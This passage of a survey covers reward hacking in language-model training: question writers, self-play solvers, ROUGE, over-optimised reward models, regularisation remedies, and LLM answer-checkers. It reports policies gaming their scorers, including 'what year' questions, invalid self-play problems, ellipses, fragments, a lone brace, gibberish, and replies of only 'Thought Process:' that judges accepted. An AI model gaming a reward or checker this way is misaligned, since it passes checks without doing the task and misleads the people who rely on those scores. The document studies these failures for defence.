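$$R_{\text{ans}}(q) = -\log\Big(1 - \max_{i \le j}\sqrt{P_{\text{start}}(i)\,P_{\text{end}}(j)} + \epsilon\Big).$$

$P_{\text{start}}(i)$ and $P_{\text{end}}(j)$ are the probabilities that the reader assigns to an answer starting at word $i$ and ending at word $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. The formula also caps the answer's length. It gives about 0.69 for a confidence of 0.5 and about 2.3 for a confidence of 0.9, whether or not the reader's answer is correct.

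People then rated questions about 200 test passages.

| Reward | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

Rewarding answerability made questions less answerable and raised the share of "what year" questions from 11.2% to 45.0%. Many HotpotQA questions ask about dates, and Xie and colleagues think the reader had learned a spurious correlation that led it to assign high confidence to questions containing "what year". One high-scoring question was "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" A sensible question about which organisation published a magazine John Stoltenberg had edited scored low, apparently because it required more reasoning.

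Rewarding relevance, by contrast, improved all three ratings. It also cut the share of questions that raters found unreadable from 11.8% to 4.4%.

Xie and colleagues explain the difference by how well each reward matched human judgement. The relevance reward rose with human ratings, while the median answerability reward was low for both answerable and unanswerable questions. They recommend checking this match before training. This check is useful, but the 0.439 correlation in the earlier study shows that the reward needs to agree with human judgement among high-scoring questions as well as overall.

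The scorers' training probably matters as well. Both did well on their own test data, with an F1 of 83.4 for the reader and 91.2 for the relevance classifier. But the reader was trained to locate answers to questions that people had written to be answerable, so it had little training in recognising bad ones, and the easiest way to raise the answerability score was to ask for a year. The relevance classifier was trained on bad questions. For each human-written question, Xie and colleagues made three faulty ones: one by taking a question from another passage, one by swapping in a name that the passage doesn't mention, and one by swapping in the wrong name from the same passage, which produces errors such as a book writing Shakespeare. Unmentioned names were a major source of error in the policy's own questions, so the easiest way to raise the relevance score was to fix a real fault.

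The relevance classifier also had gaps. It gave a high score to a question about the birth year of the singer of "Sk8er Boi", although the passage doesn't mention when she was born. In this experiment, the policy didn't learn to exploit such gaps enough to lower its ratings, but it could have with longer training.

### Questions that earn reward for being hard

Since 2025, several research groups have trained reasoning models without human-written problems. One model writes problems, and another model, or the same model in a different role, tries to solve them. The writer earns reward when the solver finds a problem difficult but not impossible. This avoids rewarding hints like "who in anglicans ?", but the writer can still earn reward for a question that makes no sense or has a wrong reference answer, because the solver can fail on those too.

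Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the solver answer each mathematics question ten times and use its most common answer as the answer key. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the writer's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

$$1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|.$$

The reward is highest when half of the attempts agree. In a hypothetical example, the writer asks for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20, a question with no single answer. If five of the ten attempts assume a square and answer 25, while the others make various other assumptions, the writer gets the full reward of 1. The solver then trains with 25 as the correct answer and learns to assume a square.

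The answer keys did get worse. When GPT-4o checked samples of 200 questions, it agreed with 79% of the keys after the first round of training, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. Harder questions would lower these figures even if every question were well posed. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore checked separately whether R-Zero's questions were valid, using the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-Sol. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

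R-Zero's filter keeps only questions on which the solver's answers agree moderately. Huang and colleagues expected it to remove ambiguous questions as well as those that were too easy or too hard. But in the fifth round, only 27.64% of the questions that passed were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The filter selects for nearly the same quantity as the writer's reward, so it can't catch questions that exploit the reward. To be safe, a filter therefore needs a score that the policy isn't already training on.

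The filter was still useful in the short run. Without it, R-Zero's average on mathematics tests fell from 49.07 to 47.35. The filter probably helped by adjusting difficulty, although it also discarded many easy, well-posed questions.

To measure the harm from invalid questions, Li and colleagues trained a solver on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version contained 507 invalid questions, which were repaired in the second version, and the other 766 questions were valid and identical in both. The solver averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics tests before training, 46.54 after training on the original set, and 49.91 after training on the repaired set, so the invalid questions cancelled out nearly all of the benefit.

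Over ten rounds, R-Zero's average fell to 34.60. By then, its majority answers were correct on only 2.06% of the valid questions, so the solver was learning mostly wrong answers even from well-posed questions. Li and colleagues train the solver to reply "INVALID" to flawed questions and penalise the writer when more than half of the solver's attempts give that reply. Together with a check for repeated types of question, this raised the tenth-round average to 51.92 and kept the share of valid questions above 94% from the fourth round on. GPT-5.6-Sol both supplied the labels for training the solver and measured the valid share, so that share, unlike the test scores, may look better than it is.

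The writer also got around R-Zero's repetition penalty, which groups questions by shared wording. By the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of the filtered questions, but their wording varied so much that the penalty's grouping method split the most common type into 22 groups.

If a model that writes questions also supplies the answer key, it can easily make a question look hard by giving a wrong answer. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the writer with 1.1 minus the solver's pass rate, plus a bonus for variety. They used GPT-5 Mini to check the writer's answers.

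| Solver's pass rate | Writer's answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90.17% |
| Above 20%, below 100% | 72.98% |
| 20% or lower | 30.65% |

The formula alone would give the highest rewards to the group in which more than two-thirds of the keys were wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore give no reward when the pass rate is 20% or lower. With this rule, the overall share of correct keys rose from 50% to 58.72% over 200 training steps. The rule also discards hard questions with correct keys. About 27% of the questions used to train the solver still had wrong keys.

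*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by having the model write short Python programs. In one type of task, the solver predicts what a program will output for a given input. The writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Running the program gives the correct answer, and a filter rejects programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs. After training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4.

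In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a system depends on its filter. With the filter, accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71, even when they rewarded the solver only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward they tried, including one based on Python's actual output. The writer had filled the training set with programs whose output could change from run to run, so there was often no stable answer to learn.

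The self-agreement reward, which gives each answer the share of the solver's 16 attempts that match it, made the problem worse. The solver's attempts agreed most easily on ambiguous tasks, so faulty tasks earned more reward than sound ones. Within about 200 steps, the solver received nearly full reward while getting almost no answers right. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs can't give ambiguous output. Unfiltered runs with a self-agreement reward still collapsed in that language, but those with a correct answer key stayed near their starting accuracy. Removing ambiguous tasks is therefore not enough if the solver's reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct.

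A model that writes problems can game its reward even when the checker is perfect. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. The theorems were meant to prepare a solver for a fixed set of about 3,300 harder ones. When the reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the writer began producing long statements made of many alternatives joined by "or". Nearly all its theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% in the target set. These theorems gave the solver more problems it could prove but helped it less with the targets.

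Bailey and colleagues prevented this by multiplying the reward by a language model's rating of whether each theorem was clearly stated and relevant to its target. The projected long-run share of targets solved was 67.1% with the rating and 65.5% without it. The gap is only slightly larger than the 1.1% variation in their estimates, and both versions clearly beat training on the targets alone. The strange theorems were a clear case of gaming, but because every proof was checked correctly, they mostly wasted effort instead of teaching the solver false answers.

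## Text metrics and learned reward models as the score

Summarization and translation tasks have no single correct answer, so developers have scored the outputs either with a formula that compares them with human-written references or with a reward model trained on human judgements.

### Word overlap as a reward

ROUGE, the usual formula for summaries, measures the words that a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, if $m$ words match, the summary has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, the F1 score used for the *Jeopardy!* rewriter simplifies to

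$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

Suppose the reference is "the mayor resigned after the bridge collapsed".

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| mayor quits over bridge disaster | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| the bridge resigned after the mayor collapsed | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The sensible summary shares only "mayor" and "bridge" with the reference. The absurd one reuses all seven words, five of them in the right order.

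Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. They compared it with a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries and with one trained both ways. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
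|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores produced the worst summaries. Their typical fault was a string of fragments at the end. One summary of a Formula One report ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same report.

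The formula suggests why fragments can raise the score. Adding a word increases $c$ by 1, so the expected score rises whenever the word's chance of adding a match is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.39, a stray "in" or "and" needs only about a one in five chance of matching.

Combining the reward with imitation training removed the fragments, because imitation training penalises unlikely word sequences. The combination also lost more than half of the ROUGE-L gain.

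Word overlap doesn't always fail this badly. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU, a similar formula for scoring translations, to train Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions. It reports results on four benchmarks comparable to those from training on a reward model. These models already wrote fluent text, so they probably produced few fragments for the reward to reinforce. BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, where two correct answers may look different. Training on one metric can also lower scores on others, as *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) found for spoken question answering.

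### Three causes of wrongly high reward

A reward model learns from comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. Their reward model gives a summary $y$ of a post $x$ a number $r(x, y)$, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred summary, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model gives preferred summaries higher numbers than rejected ones. It puts no direct constraint on the numbers for text unlike anything in the comparisons.

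*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) attributes wrongly high rewards to label errors, accidental correlations in correctly labelled data, and outputs unlike the training data.

To study label errors, they trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids and used it to reward a policy for completing partial grids. The million training grids included 500 invalid ones labelled as valid, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the policy's average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of its grids ended in 7. Fewer than 15% of its grids were valid at any point, whereas a policy that imitated the grids labelled valid succeeded 74.7% of the time.

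Pang and colleagues found that a reward model for Chinese-to-English translation had learned accidental correlations. They had trained it to predict whether each word was free of error, using translations in which experts had marked the faulty parts. The experts had correctly left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, so the reward model gave ellipses nearly the maximum score, and the policy learned to put them in more than three quarters of its translations. In another run, the policy favoured the word "conduct" and produced phrases such as "conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus".

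To study outputs unlike the training data, Pang and colleagues rewarded a summariser with a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens (words or word fragments), but after the summariser was trained, more than 90% of its summaries had two or fewer. Pang and colleagues concede that a nearly empty summary is technically faithful, so the reward also failed to require that summaries be informative.

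Ordinary testing can't reliably catch these faults, because the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. If grids ending in 7 make up 0.05% of both sets, a classifier that is wrong about all of them loses only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. The policy then produces such grids often. Pang and colleagues consider human ratings of the policy's latest outputs an effective but expensive remedy.

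### Over-optimisation

A policy can improve for a while before it starts to exploit a reward model's errors. In the Reddit experiment, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with the reward model over the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to rate the summaries. Policies that had moved a little from the starting model wrote better summaries. As policies moved further, people liked their summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. When further training on a proxy score makes the true result worse, it is called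 over-optimisation.

When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to choose the best of many candidate summaries, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with their reward models. ROUGE matched human preferences on about 57% of summary pairs from the imitation models, but only about 50%, which is chance level, on pairs from the better, reward-trained policy.

Human ratings are too expensive for mapping such curves in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers and used the larger model's ratings as the reference score.

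They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting model by

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They applied pressure in two ways. Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ answers from the unchanged starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The alternative was reinforcement learning. The gain in reference score followed a different curve for each:

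$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each curve. Roughly, $a$ describes the early improvement and $b$ describes how much errors in the proxy reduce it.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero. This happens at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak gain is 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which is a divergence of 6.25 and corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at $d = 5$. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

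Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting model, because its slope becomes infinite there.

These are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much noisier. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which had a reference score of 0.48. From 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a reference score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a pothole, with a reference score of 0.55. The reference model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and here it scored the pothole above the sponge.

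Random error alone would not produce a peak. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have equal variance, then on average half of any rise in the proxy score is a rise in the true value. More optimization pressure then brings smaller gains than the proxy score indicates, but never a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they could be optimized further before the true score fell.

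### Later tests of the curves

The rise and fall has appeared in several other settings. Direct preference methods train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the reference and found that the reinforcement learning formula still fitted these methods' results. The decline remained after correcting for answer length. *RePO* (2025) found the same rise and fall with newer models, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B.

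The 2022 study left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Up to $K \approx \log M$, moving further from the starting model can bring real gains. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement. The formula describes the best achievable result, so its curve levels off where the curve for an imperfect reward model may fall.

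In practice, extra data allows only slightly more optimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and much smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, so the result still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

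Recent work also suggests that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily safer to train on. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to choose the better of two stories, some after reasoning and others immediately. The reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed test at every model size, but the models that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as scored by a 32-billion-parameter reference model. An earlier version of one reasoning model, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

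That reference model may have been gamed too. One policy it rated highly began 94% of its stories with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the answer-at-once method in only 42 of 80 cases. The study therefore shows a gap between test accuracy and usefulness in training by one measure, but it doesn't establish which method produces stories that people would prefer.

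Larger policies may also need more caution than the 2022 results suggested. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. With Raychev and colleagues' reasoning models as the scorer, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320. Divergence and training steps are different measures, and a larger policy may move further with each step, but a fixed number of steps is not a safe limit for every size.

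### When the KL penalty works

If over-optimisation comes from moving too far from the initial policy, a KL penalty is an obvious remedy. Stiennon and colleagues used one both to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to the text the reward model was trained on.

The policy that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, uses it to compare any two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$:

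$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the proxy reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ are again the starting model and the penalty's strength. In the earlier example, the starting model writes a lone brace once in a million attempts, and the brace earns a reward of 1 while ordinary wrong answers earn 0. With $\beta = 0.04$, the exponential is about 72 billion, so the ideal policy writes the brace 72,000 times as often as all the wrong answers together. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential is only about 22,000, and the wrong answers outnumber the brace 45 to 1. The penalty works well against gaming that starts out rare, provided $\beta$ is large enough. If the starting model already produces the faulty output as often as a good one, which of the two the ideal policy favors depends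 only on the proxy reward.

The equation also implies that two outputs with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio. This protects against gaming if most of the outputs that earn full reward are honest. But training without a strong penalty sometimes reduces the share of gamed outputs, and in those cases a strong penalty hinders the reduction. In one such setting, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cancelled the reduction and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

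Extreme errors in the reward can make the KL penalty ineffective. For example, the starting model might write a certain output once in a trillion attempts, and the scorer might mistakenly give it a reward of 1,000. A policy that writes this output 1% of the time gains 10 in average reward, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.22. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not vanishingly rare, a policy can gain unlimited reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. If large errors become rare fast enough, weakening the penalty leads to real improvement. The reward models they tested appeared to meet this condition. Setting a maximum reward also rules out errors of unlimited size.

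Experimental results on the penalty are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Stopping early helps only if training ends near the peak of the reference score, which is hard to find without measuring that score. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

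Later results point both ways:

- *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 on an 8-billion-parameter policy. All of them left about as much gaming as no penalty.
- Pang and colleagues' translation policy learned to add ellipses despite a penalty of 0.1. In a separate translation task, repetition remained a problem even with large penalties.
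- In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, weaker regularisation towards the starting model gave better stories by the reference model's ratings, probably because the strongest settings held the policy back well before its peak.
- *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that well-tuned KL penalties kept training stable. Under a different objective with no such penalty, divergences that did no immediate harm to models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters coincided with severe over-optimisation in a model of 2.8 billion.

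No single divergence is therefore safe for every model. The penalty is most useful when gaming starts out rare, reward errors are bounded, and developers have some reference score for choosing $\beta$.

### Gradient regularisation

A newer remedy limits how steeply the reward changes around the policy, and leaves the distance from the starting model free. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

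$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_\theta) - \gamma\,\big\lVert \nabla_\theta J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_\theta) \big\rVert^2.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta J_{\text{proxy}}$ measures how the average proxy score responds to small changes in the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty on the gradient's size. The method assumes that gaming often depends on exact details. For example, a particular arrangement of brackets may fool a judge when a slightly different one would not, which creates a sharp peak in the proxy score. A good answer usually remains good after small changes, so the proxy score is flatter around it.

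The method estimates the penalty's effect by comparing the gradient at the current parameters with the gradient at slightly shifted ones. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds the policy took to generate its answers.

The clearest test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The scorer was either a rule that checked the final answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on test problems, in per cent.

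| Regularisation | 0.5B policy, rule | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 20.7 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 24.2 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 41.0 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the policy began filling its answers with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The larger policy ended at 1.9% accuracy, far worse than before training. Both remedies prevented this, and gradient regularisation preserved more accuracy. But even with gradient regularisation, policies trained on the judge did worse than unregularised policies trained on the rule, so the remedy only partly makes up for a weak scorer.

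The size of the gradient was another warning sign, rising as the gaming began in the unregularised runs with the judge. Developers can easily track it during training because it needs no reference score, but a spike may mean only that the policy is learning fast. In a separate summarisation run, Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the KL penalty's starting model with the current policy. The gradient spiked after each replacement, while the reward was rising quickly, and later fell along with the reward model's errors.

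With a 1-billion-parameter policy, those periodic resets raised the share of summaries that a reference model preferred to human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the KL penalty alone did not match this gain, which supports the view that distance from the starting model is only part of the problem.

Gradient regularisation fails if the scorer's mistake is broad and flat. A general preference for long answers is a plausible example, since adding or removing a sentence would barely change the score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then steer the policy towards the error, and that the gradient would not help detect it. They did not see this happen in their experiments.

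Their theory also assumes that outputs vary continuously and that similar outputs have similar true value. Text is discrete, and in mathematics changing a single digit can make a correct answer wrong. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental, and some of the experiments are weaker than the maths test. On general instructions, the 3-billion-parameter policy's answers beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation and 52.8% with a KL penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano judged these answers and had also supplied the preferences for training the reward model, so the comparison can't show whether the policy gamed GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences.

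## Language models that check answers

Many mathematics and science problems have one correct answer, so the scorer only has to check whether the policy's answer matches it. Developers first used programs with hand-written rules. Many now add a language model, because a correct answer can take more forms than the rules cover. The models accept some correct answers that the rules miss, but they also accept outputs that contain no answer, like the lone brace in the opening example.

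### What the rules reject

In two problems that Huang and colleagues examined, a rule-based checker marked a model's correct answer wrong when it was written in a different form from the reference answer. The model answered 45° where the reference was the angle $\pi/4$, and $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ where the reference was $C_n^4$.

To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 model-written answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o compare each one with the correct answer. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. They then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers from one of the stronger models. About 99% or more of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but all three rejected many correct answers. The simplest checker, which mostly compares text, rejected 14% of them on average. The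 other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, rejected 7% to 8%.

The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder and more varied material. On Skywork-OR1, the most difficult of the four datasets, they rejected 12% to 22% of correct answers. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance, they rejected 42% to 65%. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems whose answers are less predictable in form.

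Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors and find that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. For example, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to one set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Both patterns have exceptions. For instance, one rule-based checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

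If a checker rejects a correct answer during training, the policy misses a chance to learn from it, but if the checker accepts a wrong answer, the policy may learn to produce more like it.

### Rules first, then a model

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods in the hybrid checker from the opening example, where the model rechecks only what the rules reject. If $V$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the result is

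$$V_{\text{hybrid}}(y) = \max\{V_{\text{rule}}(y),\, V_{\text{model}}(y)\}.$$

This design accepts every correct answer that the rules recognise, and the model can accept others that the rules miss. But the rules don't protect against gaming. A brace submitted as an answer always fails the rules, so whether it earns reward depends entirely on the model.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with several checkers, including three hybrids. The first hybrid used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specially trained for checking. The second used General-Verifier, a model of similar size that another group had fine-tuned for checking. The third used R1-Distill-Verifier, the team's own fine-tuned version of the first model. The first two columns show average scores on six mathematics tests after training on DeepScaleR or Skywork-OR1. The third column shows scores on GPQA-Diamond,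 a set of difficult science questions, after training on WebInstruct-Verified.

| Checker | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and the untuned model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

With the untuned model, the hybrid scored 2.3 points higher than rules alone and took 25.7% longer to train. The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and a gap of this size between single runs could partly be chance. But General-Verifier beat rules alone on all three datasets, with the largest gain on science, where rules reject the most correct answers. *TinyV*, a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, used a similar two-stage design and gained 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking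 6% longer.

### A more accurate checker that was easier to game

To make R1-Distill-Verifier, Huang and colleagues had a small reasoning model compare answers with the correct ones. They kept the comparisons whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them. Among answers that rule-based checks had rejected, the fine-tuned model accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

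Training with this better checker produced worse results. On DeepScaleR, the reward rose sharply at about step 450, but the reference score from GPT-4o did not rise and later fell steeply. The policy's accuracy on the mathematics tests then collapsed, which the table does not show because it reports the best checkpoint. The two scores diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and at about step 200 on the science questions, where the gap reached about 0.2. After the science run, the policy was slightly worse than before training.

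Most of the outputs that exploited the checker were either a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. In one case the output was a brace, which the checker interpreted as meaningful. In another, the correct answer was 2,039,191 and the policy wrote a long string of random characters. The checker copied the string into its reasoning and, without further analysis, declared the two answers equivalent.

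Huang and colleagues saw no gaming in the run with the untuned checker, although that checker also accepted many symbols and much gibberish when they tested it directly. They suggest that their policy was too weak to find those flaws. Lyu and colleagues later compared the same two checkers in three pairs of runs on hard problems, using a smaller policy that they had first fine-tuned to occasionally produce known patterns. The policy gamed the fine-tuned checker in all three runs and the untuned checker in one. On ordinary answers, the fine-tuned checker was again more accurate, at 97.9% versus 93.3%.

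Lyu and colleagues' measurements also suggest why Huang and colleagues' direct tests did not reveal the difference. Huang and colleagues averaged over several symbols, and the fine-tuned checker's acceptance rate was only slightly higher than the other checker's, at 29.5% against 23.6%. For the brace alone, Lyu and colleagues found rates of 63% and 13%. A policy can exploit a checker with only one symbol that works, so an average over many symbols can make a dangerous checker look much like a safer one.

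### A policy that wrote only "Thought process:"

Much larger judges have the same weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B was the policy and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, about ten times its size, was the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the policy's response. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy diverged sharply from its starting model.

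Afterwards, the team gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of them and with "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The judge accepted about 90% of the replies.

These phrases often come before a correct solution, so the policy had probably written them many times while earning reward for solving problems correctly. In this run, it learned to stop after them. The run's KL penalty had a strength of 0.01, a quarter of the value in the earlier calculation for the brace, and was far too weak to matter.

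### How judges compare

Zhao and colleagues then tested how often other judges accept such openings. The table shows the acceptance rates for "Thought process:" on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and on questions from many subjects. It also gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test made of ordinary model answers that people have checked. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Acceptance on MATH | Acceptance on many subjects |
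|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5 | 88.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 87.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 24.2 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 22.3 | 28.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 23.8 | 0.5 |
| General-Verifier | 67.7 | 55.2 | 17.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

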